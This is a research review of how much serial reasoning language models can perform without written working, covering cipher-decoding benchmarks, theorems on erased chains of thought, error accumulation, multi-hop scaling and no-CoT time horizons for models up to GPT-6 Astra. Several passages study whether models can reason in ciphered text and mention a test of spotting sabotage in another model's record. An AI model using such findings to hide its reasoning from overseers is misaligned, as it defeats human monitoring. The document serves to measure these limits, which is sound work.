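When a model may write out its working, finding the rule is often the hardest part. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gave models three plain texts with their encoded versions and asked them to decode a fourth text. The benchmark applies nine ciphers to 262 short texts, and an answer counts only if every character is correct. The table shows five of the ciphers and the average over all nine.

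| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 13 | 83% | 60% | 73% |
| Atbash (A becomes Z, B becomes Y) | 75% | 79% | 59% |
| Text written backwards | 64% | 15% | 11% |
| Neighbouring characters swapped | 7% | 32% | 0.4% |
| Vigenère | 2% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Average of all nine | 45% | 41% | 26% |

Once a solver knows the rule, each of these five ciphers can be decoded in parallel, so serial depth can't explain why the scores range from 0.4% to 83%. Even the Vigenère keyword is easy to find in principle, because subtracting a plaintext from its encoded version, letter by letter, leaves the keyword repeated.

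To separate finding the rule from applying it, Li and colleagues repeated the test with the name of the cipher in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1's score rose by 31.8 points and o1-mini's by 14.5, which means they had often failed because they hadn't identified the cipher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only 5.3 points. The models still had to work out any key, so the comparison doesn't show how well they apply a rule they fully know.

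Slips that build up over a long text explain only part of o1's errors and almost none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The short texts averaged 70 characters and the long ones 182. If independent slips were the only problem, o1's score of 47.6% on short texts would imply about 15% on long ones, but it got 34.4%. Claude's score hardly changed, from 48.7% on short texts to 47.9% on long ones.

Models also relied partly on guessing from context, as they had with shift ciphers. They often replaced a word with a synonym, which letter-by-letter decoding would not produce. When Li and colleagues added noise to the 40 most predictable texts, Claude's accuracy fell from 59% to 25%.

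A system can also apply rules almost perfectly without being able to find new ones. Bruton, Beloucif and Megyesi (2026), in *Attention-Augmented LSTMs for Automatic Homophonic Ciphertext Decipherment*, trained a small recurrent network on historical ciphers that give each letter several possible codes. The network deciphered text almost perfectly when the keys used codes from its training, but it failed on other codes.

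In the hardest of these tests, the model isn't even told the language of the original text. In *Rashid*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) created "new" languages by scrambling the alphabets of ten real ones, so that the French "Ceci est une phrase" became "Qâqi âlz ùsâ nyfélâ". They wanted to study how models learn an unfamiliar language from a prompt, so they first checked whether GPT-5.1 could undo the cipher. They gave it 150 texts from five of the languages, along with sample translations and word meanings, and told it to guess the original language, then guess the encoding method, then decode the text and translate it.

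GPT-5.1 failed at every stage. For four of the five languages, it usually guessed that the original language was English, and the texts it "decoded" had almost nothing in common with the originals. Its English translations scored 36 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones, compared with 42 when it treated the text as a new language and relied on the samples and word meanings, and 61 on the same texts without a cipher. Its translations therefore drew on the supplied vocabulary, and its attempts at decoding did not help. Bafna and colleagues accept that a model with suitable training, more text or a better set-up might succeed, and they did not explore chain-of-thought prompting.

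Later in 2026, models given much more time did break old ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took six hours to solve a previously unsolved coded Napoleonic message from 1809. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) adds that the engineer Carter Church gave the model only a blurry scan, so it had to transcribe the marks as well as break the code. Schneier's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, but this result is less certain because a comment on the post links to a claimed refutation.

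Schneier attributes this kind of result to models being good at tasks that involve a lot of searching and testing. Breaking a cipher suits that approach because only the right key produces readable text. Models can still do poorly without such feedback. *ACTS* (2026) asked a model to name the type of cipher from the encoded text alone. The model was right 30.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for a random forest, a much simpler statistical classifier.

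The strongest current models can therefore recover at least some unknown ciphers if they have hours to try out ideas. Those hours include an enormous number of forward passes, so these successes are not evidence of what a model can decode in a single pass.

### Using what the model has decoded

Bafna and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 multiple-choice questions, story endings and inference problems in their scrambled languages. It did best when it first translated the text into English and then solved the problem in English, even though the prompt for the direct method contained the same information. This fits the idea that a written translation lets the model use all its layers on the problem itself, but GPT-5.1 may also be better at solving problems in English.

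A model that writes all its working in the cipher would have even fewer layers left for reasoning. The hypothetical 40-layer model from earlier can do five hops per written step in plain text. In the cipher, it has to spend 10 layers on decoding at every step and also encode whatever it writes next. If encoding takes another 10 layers, only 20 remain, which is enough for two hops.

In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) found that models can often translate a cipher accurately but reason much less accurately when they have to reason in it. Models would show this pattern if decoding repeatedly used up layers. They would also show it if they lacked practice, since few texts contain long arguments in cipher. Both explanations could be true.

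A tester could measure how much serial computation decoding takes by giving a model the same chains of hops twice, once with the starting value in plain text and once in cipher, and allowing only a single token as the answer. If the number of hops the model could follow fell from 5 to 3.5, decoding would take as much serial computation as one and a half hops. A control question that asks only for the starting value would show whether the model can decode the cipher at all.

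Decoding a familiar code might not reduce the number of hops a model can complete. Qwen3-8B does most of its searching in layers 13 to 22, so it could decode a word by layer 10 and still complete as many hops as it would with an uncoded word. Varying the length of the coded word would then help to distinguish the ciphers. With a simple shift, a longer word should not reduce the number of hops, provided that the model can still read the word reliably. With composed substitution tables, each doubling of the length adds another round of combining, which should eventually leave room for fewer hops.

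## Comparing results with and without written working

A model that must answer at once may get a seven-step problem wrong because it ran out of serial steps, or because it doesn't know how to solve the problem. Giving the same model the same questions again and letting it write out its working helps to tell these apart. If A(k) is the accuracy on problems with k steps, the benefit of writing is

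gap(k) = A(k) with working − A(k) without working.

If longer problems were harder only because they needed rarer knowledge, accuracy would fall both with and without written working. If the model knows the method but can't fit the steps into a single forward pass, accuracy should fall only without written working, and the gap between the two conditions should grow as problems get longer.

### How the gap grows

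*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* made this comparison on three models. The table gives the results for the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, on competition problems (MATH) and school word problems (GSM8K).

| Estimated steps | MATH problems | Without working | With working | Gap in points | GSM8K problems | Without working | With working | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 | 45.5% | 88.3% | 42.8 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 43.7 |
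| 2–3 | 336 | 31.0% | 88.4% | 57.4 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 41.0 |
| 4–6 | 175 | 21.7% | 85.1% | 63.4 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 73.5 |
| 7 or more | 52 | 15.4% | 82.7% | 67.3 | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% | 85.8 |

Accuracy with written working hardly depends on the number of steps, so the longer problems can't be much harder in other ways. But the figures in the last row are imprecise. The 7.1% is one correct answer out of 14, and the 95% interval around 15.4% runs from about 8% to 28%.

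The step counts are also rough, because they include every calculation, whether or not it depends on an earlier one. Finding the total cost of five kinds of item, for example, may take five multiplications and four additions, which count as nine steps. But the multiplications can all happen at once and the additions can be done in three rounds, so the serial depth is only four. The table therefore measures the amount of calculation as much as its serial depth.

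Memorised answers don't explain the gap, because written working still added 60 to 65 points for each of the three models on a version of GSM8K with new names and numbers. On two multiple-choice benchmarks of general knowledge and school science, it added at most 4.6 points. This gain may be small because the questions need few serial steps, but the models may also have seen them in training, and scores of up to 95% without working left little room for improvement.

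The results on programming tasks are hard to use. Without written working, Qwen2.5-32B's scores by depth average about 16%, but the paper gives its overall score as 62.2%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Writing also gives a model more computation of every kind, not only more serial steps. According to the paper, its design can't separate the effect of the extra serial steps from that of the other extra computation. One way to separate them is to let the model write its working, then replace the working with the same number of meaningless tokens before the model answers.

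### Three theorems about erased working

He and colleagues study this kind of replacement in theory and in experiments. They call it erasing the chain, which covers any replacement that does not depend on what the model wrote, such as filler tokens, random tokens or a copy of the question. Their theorems compare the accuracy after erasure with the task's ceiling, which is the best accuracy any shallow circuit can reach. The circuit's depth must stay within a fixed limit as the input length n grows, and its size must stay within a fixed power of n. Otherwise, the circuit for any given length could store every answer. For products of four elements of the group A5, that would take 60⁴ entries, or about 13 million.

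The ceiling depends on the questions as well as the operation. If the usual conjecture about shallow circuits holds, the ceiling for long random lists from A5 is 1/60, which is no better than guessing. The ceiling is close to 1 if almost every list has at most three elements that change anything, because a shallow circuit can pick out those elements and multiply them. For the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, the ceiling is 1/60, twice the 1/120 expected from guessing, because a shallow circuit can count the rearrangements that take an odd number of swaps and so rule out half of the possible answers.

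All three theorems use the fact that a fixed number of forward passes is still a shallow computation. If one pass is a circuit of depth d, three in a row have depth of about 3d, which does not grow with the input.

By the Necessity theorem, a model whose chain has been erased can't score above the ceiling. The model may have run thousands of passes to write its chain, but the replacement contains no information from them. The answer depends only on the question and the replacement. One shallow computation produces the replacement and a further pass produces the answer, so the combined computation is still shallow.

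Depth, the next theorem, rules out a shortcut for writing the chain. Suppose a shallow program tries to imitate the chains that a model writes. Let η be the average distance between the imitated chains and the real ones, where 0 means that the two have identical probabilities and 1 means that they never overlap. Then

model's accuracy − ceiling ≤ η.

To prove this, He and colleagues replace the model's own chain with the imitated one, which lowers its accuracy by at most η. The imitation does not depend on the real chain, so using it counts as erasing the real chain, and Necessity limits the resulting accuracy to the ceiling. For example, if a model gets 90% of long A5 products right, any shallow imitation of its chains must be at a distance of at least 0.88 from them.

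The last theorem, Locality, concerns the finished chain. The model produces its answer in one more pass, which is a shallow computation. So whenever the model answers correctly, a shallow circuit could compute the answer from the question and the chain. The model must have done any serial work beyond a single pass while writing the chain.

The theorems hold for any training method, and they don't require the chain to be readable or to describe the model's reasoning accurately. They also apply to looped models, as long as the number of loops does not grow with the input.

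### Erasing the working in practice

He and colleagues first tested small transformers that they had trained to write the running product after each element. On the group A5, these models were always right on lists of up to 128 elements when they wrote this chain. With the chain erased, they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer scored 71% to 80% with their chains, but still scored at the guessing level without them.

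The researchers also trained four-layer models to write only some of the running products. These models all did no better than guessing, even when they had to combine only two new elements per written step. The researchers take this as evidence that the chain must grow with the input. But other four-layer models, trained to give the running product at every position without a chain, could track about 30 elements in one pass. Two elements is well within that limit, so the models with shorter chains probably failed because their training did not teach them the method.

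A test on Qwen3-32B shows that the gap between accuracy with and without written working reveals little about a task. The model had to work out group products described in words, or count marked items in a text whose length grew with n. The table gives its accuracy with its own chain of thought of up to 2,048 tokens, and with filler instead.

| Task | n = 4 | n = 6 | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
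| Products in A5 | 62% → 1% | 37% → 2% | 29% → 1% | 4% → 2% |
| Products in Z60 | 60% → 1% | 32% → 2% | 14% → 1% | 1% → 1% |
| Products in A4 × Z5 | 65% → 3% | 45% → 3% | 24% → 1% | 4% → 3% |
| Counting marked items | 99% → 97% | 99% → 65% | 97% → 38% | 97% → 17% |

The theorems set a low upper limit on accuracy without the chain only for A5. A shallow circuit can solve the other three tasks perfectly, and He and colleagues had expected erasing the chain to barely reduce accuracy on them. But accuracy fell about as much on Z60 and A4 × Z5 as on A5, and the loss on counting grew from 2 points to 80. A gap that grows with length can therefore appear on a task that needs no serial depth. This is consistent with the theorems, which set no lower limit on accuracy without the chain.

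The same caution applies to ordinary mathematics, where nobody knows the ceiling. He and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller reasoning models on MATH-500, and also tested Qwen3-32B on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American school competition. After a model had written its chain of thought, they replaced the chain and made the model answer immediately.

Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the four models' scores on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 points. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. Scores with random tokens, a repeated question or an empty chain were within 11 points of those with filler, so the strangeness of the filler explains little of the loss. The models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500 problems, with the largest model solving the most.

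When Qwen3-32B had to answer after only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of its chain of thought, it solved 13%, 33% and 60% of the AIME 2024 problems, respectively. The shortened chain already contained the correct answer for 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems. The model therefore seems mostly to have copied an answer it had already written, and rarely to have finished the remaining work without writing it out.

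Shuffling the sentences of the finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. One of the shuffled sentences still states the answer, so this result does not show that the order was unimportant while the model was writing. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing them, although 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains still contained the answer. That drop shows only that the model could not read the scrambled text. He et al. prove that two models can write identical chains and react to shuffling in opposite ways.

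### What the theorems leave open

The theorems apply to a given model only when the input is long enough, and they don't specify how long. He and colleagues had to measure that length. On A5, without a chain of thought, two-layer models tracked about 8 elements, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. Accuracy fell beyond those lengths, as the theory predicts, but the theory doesn't give the corresponding length for Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers.

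Known limits that don't depend on a conjecture are even less practical. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* is motivated by a proof that a transformer with L layers can't compose L functions in one pass if the prompt is long enough. For Qwen2.5-7B, the required number of tokens has more than 10³⁴ digits, so the theorem can't explain a failure on a prompt of a few hundred tokens.

The required length of the chain is also an open question. Arguments from depth imply that the number of sequential steps must grow with the input, but not how fast. He and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that an accurate model needs a chain of at least about n / log n tokens for products in A5.

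### Errors that accumulate

When a model can write out its working, its number of layers limits only the serial computation it can do per token, but each written step can be wrong. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, the probability of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

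Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest chain H that a model completes with probability s:

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | Reach at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 37% | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 90% | 2,231 steps |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model complete ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Raising accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely change scores on a benchmark of short questions, but it would increase the number of steps the model can complete from about 200 to 2,000.

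Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by giving models everything they needed to know. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned common words whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and reported the new running total, without written working. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by turn 15.

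A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far above the rate on the first turn, so the error rate must have risen during the task. Sinha and colleagues found two causes by editing the earlier answers in the conversation. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself was a problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame this. But when the researchers inserted wrong answers, all of these models made more new mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning, and size did not help. The scoring did not cause this effect, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

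Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting other models to write out their steps did not remove the effect. The trained models did not refer back to their earlier totals in their reasoning, which may be why the errors did not influence them.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single turn and measured how many they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, no model tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could add up more than six. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps. These were the leading models of 2025, and later ones may well manage more.

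A list of numbers can be added in parallel, so the limit of six does not come from the architecture. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, where the order matters. Without written working, no model could multiply even two matrices. The models failed at a single operation, as Qwen3 did on A5, so the test doesn't measure how many operations they could chain.

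A further experiment tested whether writing helps only by adding computation. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B answer many times without working, using about as many tokens in total as its written reasoning, and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy only slightly, so on this task, generating tokens in sequence helped much more than generating about the same number in parallel.

### Average results can hide the pattern

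Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models written arithmetic procedures and let them show their working. Each step combined two earlier values by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Among models that showed their steps, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%.

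A single model with a constant error rate that scored 63% on 5 steps would score only about 0.015% on 95. The 20% average is much higher because it combines very different models, some of which scored near zero even on short procedures. The formula for reach should therefore not be applied to an average over models.

Models made arithmetic mistakes, but many replies also skipped steps or gave no answer. Accuracy fell by 24 points when a step could use values from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest value, so finding an earlier result in the text is a separate source of error. Similarly, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that inserting blocks of text into a long task harmed a counter that the model had to write and read back far more than it harmed the work within each step.

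### Correcting errors along the way

The formula pⁿ no longer applies if a system can catch its mistakes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for each move in a separate request that contained only the information needed for that move, and repeated the request until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

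1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

If each vote is 99% accurate, a lead of three votes would give about a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of four would raise that to about 99%. The system made every move correctly using a relatively small model without reasoning.

Voting works here because the researchers had already divided the task into steps, and because wrong answers rarely match. It would not help with a mistake that a model makes most of the time. Separate requests also keep earlier errors out of the model's context, which prevents self-conditioning. *LEAD* (2026) argues that dividing up a long task is necessary for stable execution. GPT-5's 2,176 additions in a single turn suggest that this claim is too strong, at least for simple steps.

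Asking a model to check its own work is less reliable. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the running total in every turn, Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once) sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The same limit applies to any method that depends on writing more.

What stays in that window also matters. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint, through 196 calls to simple tools. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call. A model with 99% accuracy per call would succeed about 14% of the time. gpt-oss-120b returned the right fingerprint in 21 of 34 completed runs (62%). Another 71 runs produced no fingerprint, though some were development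 runs that the researchers had stopped. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate to 20%.

The model's success rate fell sharply when the service deleted its reasoning after each call, even though the calls and their results remained. Putting the same reasoning in the visible reply instead of its usual channel did not help, and the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. A test that allows written working must therefore specify whether the model can still read it later, and in what form.

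### How many tokens a task needs

Even a model that never makes mistakes may need a long chain of thought. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) derives minimum chain lengths from a simplified picture of a transformer called a bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). A BAPO splits the text at an arbitrary point. Information from before the split can influence the next token only through a summary of *a* bits, made without knowledge of what follows, and through at most *b* tokens that attention fetches. Both limits stay fixed as the input grows.

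One of their tasks, majority, is to decide whether a list of n bits contains more ones than zeros. A summary of *a* bits can take only 2ᵃ values, so among more than 2ᵃ different beginnings of the list, at least two must have the same summary. Tomlinson and colleagues construct the lists so that attention also fetches the same tokens for both beginnings. The model then can't distinguish them, even though some ending makes the correct answer "yes" for one and "no" for the other. They extend the argument to every token of the chain and prove that a chain much shorter than the list can't always lead to the correct answer.

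The paper proves the same kind of bound for two other tasks. The first is to decide whether a list contains two numbers that, added to its last number, give a multiple of a given number. The second is to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph, for which the written working has to grow at least in proportion to the number of links. Following a series of lookups takes far fewer tokens. For f(f(f(3))), three tokens are enough, one per lookup, even if the table has a thousand entries.

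These bounds do not measure serial depth. A single threshold gate can decide majority, yet under the BAPO limits the task needs a long chain of thought because so much information has to reach one token. This could also explain why Qwen3-32B needed its chain of thought to count marked items. A model may need written working because a task takes many serial steps or because a lot of information has to reach one token, and comparing results with and without working can't by itself distinguish the two.

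The experiments fit the theory, though they can't confirm that actual transformers have these exact limits. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's accuracy on all three tasks fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was almost perfect on inputs of up to 101 items, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to input length. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority and number-matching problems.

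Tomlinson and colleagues also switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to write exactly 50, 100 or 200 words before answering. On the number and graph tasks, 50 or 100 words closed only part of the gap, but 200 words gave near-perfect accuracy even on the largest inputs. On the majority task, the model often refused to count step by step, so its low scores are weak evidence of how many words that task needs.

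A fixed token budget can make accuracy fall with length even if the model's error rate stays the same. He and colleagues allowed Qwen3-32B up to 2,048 tokens for products in A5, and its accuracy fell from 62% with 4 elements to 7.5% with 12. If each element carried the same risk of error, accuracy with 12 would be about 24% (0.62³). The model may have made more errors per step in longer chains, or it may have run out of tokens before finishing. Reporting how many chains reached the token limit would help distinguish these explanations.

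## How the capacity scales

A model may be able to perform more hidden steps if it has more layers or parameters, trains on more data or on data in a better order, or runs the same layers several times. Experiments that change only one of these factors mostly use small networks trained from scratch. For the largest models, researchers usually report a time horizon, which measures hidden work by how long it would take a person.

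### Data and layers for each extra hop

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a 12-layer transformer, on invented facts about 500 people. The facts used 20 relations, such as "instructor" in "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The training text included every fact and a random selection of questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", each with a one-word answer. They then tested the model on questions left out of training, so it had to combine the facts itself.

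With 20,000 training questions, the model got 99.9% of two-hop questions right. It learned almost nothing from the same number of three-hop or four-hop questions, so the researchers increased the number of questions in stages. The counts below are calculated from their published ratios.

| Hops | Possible questions | Largest training set that failed | Smallest training set that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
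| 2 | 40,000 | none | 20,000 (99.9% accuracy) |
| 3 | 800,000 | 100,000 (4.9%) | 200,000 (94.6%) |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 1,000,000 (6.3%) | 2,000,000 (100%) |

Each extra hop required roughly ten times as many examples, which Yao and colleagues describe as exponential growth. Three data points are few for fitting a curve, and the factor depends on the dataset. On a smaller dataset with 10 relations, it was about five for the third hop and four for the fourth.

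The number of possible combinations seems to matter more than the length of the chain. When the researchers used a single relation for each of the first two hops of the four-hop questions, 20,000 examples were again enough. A model might therefore learn a long chain from relatively few examples if the chain always follows the same pattern.

Training the model on two-hop questions first and longer ones in later stages cut the number of four-hop questions it needed from two million to 100,000. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped only modestly, although an equal mixture had been enough in the earlier experiment on composing functions. Scaling GPT-2 up to 770 million parameters did not remove the need for large amounts of data.

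To find out which layers handle each hop, Yao and colleagues replaced the last token's residual stream with one from a question that had a different intermediate person. Changing the first person in the chain had the most effect in layer 1, and changing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3. Changing later people had an effect in higher layers. The model was therefore doing one hop after another, so the number of layers it needs is proportional to the number of hops.

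Pointer doubling would need fewer layers, but it is hard to use on remembered facts. When a table is in the prompt, the model can spread a combined table over the positions of its entries. To combine "teacher of" with "instructor of" from memory before it knows the starting person, it would have to hold an answer for every possible person in the streams of a few words. Yao and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the number of layers L for k hops,

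L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where p is the number of bits per value, d the width and H the number of attention heads. The bound holds for some sets of relations and assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the starting person.

In practice, the bound excludes very little. For the smallest GPT-2 with 32-bit values, 8pdH is about 2.4 million, so a single layer satisfies the bound for any chain with fewer hops than that. The evidence that the number of layers must grow with the number of hops comes from the trained model's behavior, and it covers chains of at most four hops.

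### Layers and parameters in large models

In the tests on reference chains, larger and deeper models did only slightly better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has about eleven times as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B, but its reach was less than half a line longer.

Sheffield and colleagues found that open-weight models have not become much deeper in recent years. Developers have mostly added serial computation by having models write more. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how many layers their models have, but Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any were more than twice as deep as the deepest open one. If that is right, extra layers explain little of the improvement in models' scores when they answer without written working, at least before GPT-6 Astra.

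### Measuring hidden work in minutes

The evaluation organisation METR introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A tester estimates how long each task takes a person, records whether the model succeeds, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted chance of success is 50%.

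If t is the human time and h the 50% horizon, the usual S-shaped curve is

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵃ),

where a larger *a* means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. At t = h, the formula gives 1/2 whatever the value of *a*.

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt applied this method to math problems that models had to answer without written working. He estimated a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the horizon of leading models was doubling about every nine months. For models that did better when the prompt repeated the problem, he used the higher score.

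The human times are estimates by Opus 4.5. Greenblatt asked it, with reasoning switched on, how long a typical AIME participant would need for each problem. He thought the estimates looked roughly reasonable but said that timing actual people would be better. If all the times were too long by the same factor, the horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. Errors that vary from problem to problem are more harmful because they flatten the curve.

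### GPT-6 Astra's time horizon

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used competition mathematics to test GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes without written working, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt's trend, continued from Opus 4.5, would have reached about 7 minutes by then. AISI had little time for testing, and it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

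*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 benchmarks on many subjects. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, which made the curve hard to fit. If a model solves nearly all the short tasks and the suite has few long ones, the data barely constrain where the curve crosses 50%. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The table shows how much this changed the estimate based on the 31 benchmarks with short answers.

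| Benchmarks in the fit | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to far beyond the longest tasks |
| All 31 and ten imaginary ones | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| Only those without near-perfect scores | 9 minutes | not given |

A reader objected that the imaginary scores are not data. The researchers replied that Astra still fails many short puzzles, so it is very unlikely to solve day-long tasks without writing anything. Adding three imaginary benchmarks (4, 8 and 16 hours) instead of ten gives an estimate of 43 minutes. The researchers' best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

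The estimate from 897 competition mathematics problems, which required no imaginary tasks, was about 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41 minutes. This supports AISI's result, although the same contamination could have affected both tests.

The horizon also varies widely between tasks, which a single figure doesn't show. Astra's was about 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, and more than two hours on a test of spotting sabotage in a record of another model's actions. The median over the 16 benchmarks with usable fits was two to three minutes. How long a task takes people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a model that cannot write out its reasoning.

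### Why horizons grow faster than hop counts

Astra's horizon in AISI's test is 8.6 times Sol's, but Subramani estimates that the number of remembered facts it can chain rose only from two or three to four or five. Gains were also uneven before Astra. Scores on mathematics and fact chains climbed from one generation to the next, but without examples, GPT-5.4 got only one node further than GPT-4o on star graphs.

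Part of the difference comes from the shape of the curve. With the ten imaginary benchmarks, the fitted value of *a* for Astra was 0.554. On such a shallow curve, doubling the odds of success at every length multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/0.554), or about 3.5. The horizon rises 8.6-fold if the odds rise only 3.3-fold, as they do when a model goes from solving 50% of a set of problems to solving 77%. A shallow curve also makes the horizon depend heavily on the chosen threshold. On this fit, Astra's horizon is 19 minutes at 50% and 1.5 minutes at 80%.

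Greater knowledge can also lengthen a horizon without adding serial steps. Someone who remembers the formula n(n + 1)/2 can add the numbers from 1 to 100 in three operations instead of 99. But knowledge can't explain the whole improvement. Opus 4.5 already knew almost every fact in Greenblatt's chains and still did badly when it had to connect them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra did much better on tasks that need serial reasoning and little knowledge, such as lookups and abstract grid puzzles. It solved only 24% of crossword clues, which depend heavily on vocabulary.

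A newer model may also do more in each step. Opus 4.5 solved more than four times as many of Greenblatt's arithmetic expressions as GPT-4 did. Opus 4.5 may fit more operations into one pass, or it may only make fewer mistakes on each operation. Testing both models on single operations would help separate these explanations.

There is better evidence that models have learned to do more work in parallel. Filler tokens did not help GPT-4, but they helped Opus 4.5 and help Astra even more. Adding 500 of them raised Astra's accuracy on competition problems from 77% to about 89%. Much of the work that takes a person a long time can be done in parallel, so a model can become able to do tasks that take people many minutes longer without using a longer chain of dependent steps.

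Better prompts explain less of the difference between models. Greenblatt gave GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 the same kinds of prompt, with the same number of examples, and the gap between them was still large. Prompting may explain some of Astra's lead, because the researchers told it to answer from immediate recall, an instruction they had not given other models.

The contrast also partly reflects a difference in models. Most of the short reaches come from open models with fewer than 35 billion parameters, while the long horizons come from the largest commercial ones. The number of steps did rise for Astra. It made no mistakes on a lookup task with up to ten hops, presumably with the tables in the prompt. In an informal test on random programs of additions, subtractions and bitwise operations, it followed chains about three times as long as any other OpenAI model could. An earlier version gave a ratio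 of four, but it let Astra predict some of the results from statistical regularities without doing every step.

Most of the rise in horizons before Astra probably came from parallel work and more reliable steps. Astra also seems to have gained serial steps, which is why its architecture has attracted so much attention.

### Running the same layers again

A typical looped model has a few ordinary layers at the start, a middle block of layers that runs several times, and a few ordinary layers at the end. The output of each loop becomes the input to the next. Many designs also feed the output of the first layers into every loop, so that information about the text isn't lost in later loops. Each loop takes as much computation as running the same number of separate layers as the block contains, but it adds no weights to store.

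Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much of the benefit of separate layers a loop provides. They trained 116 models that all ran 20 layers per token. The ordinary ones had 20 different layers. The looped ones had two at each end and a middle block of eight, four or two layers, which ran two, four or eight times. The researchers then fitted an effective number of parameters,

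effective parameters = N_once + r^φ × N_rec,

where N_once counts the parameters that the model uses once, N_rec those in the repeated block and r the number of loops. If φ were 1, running a block again would be as good as adding new layers. If φ were 0, it would be useless.

The fitted exponent was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Running the block four times made it equivalent to a block about 1.9 times its size, and running it eight times made it equivalent to one about 2.6 times its size. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary model with a billion. The gap remained in a test that used about 20 times as much computation as the largest runs in the fit.

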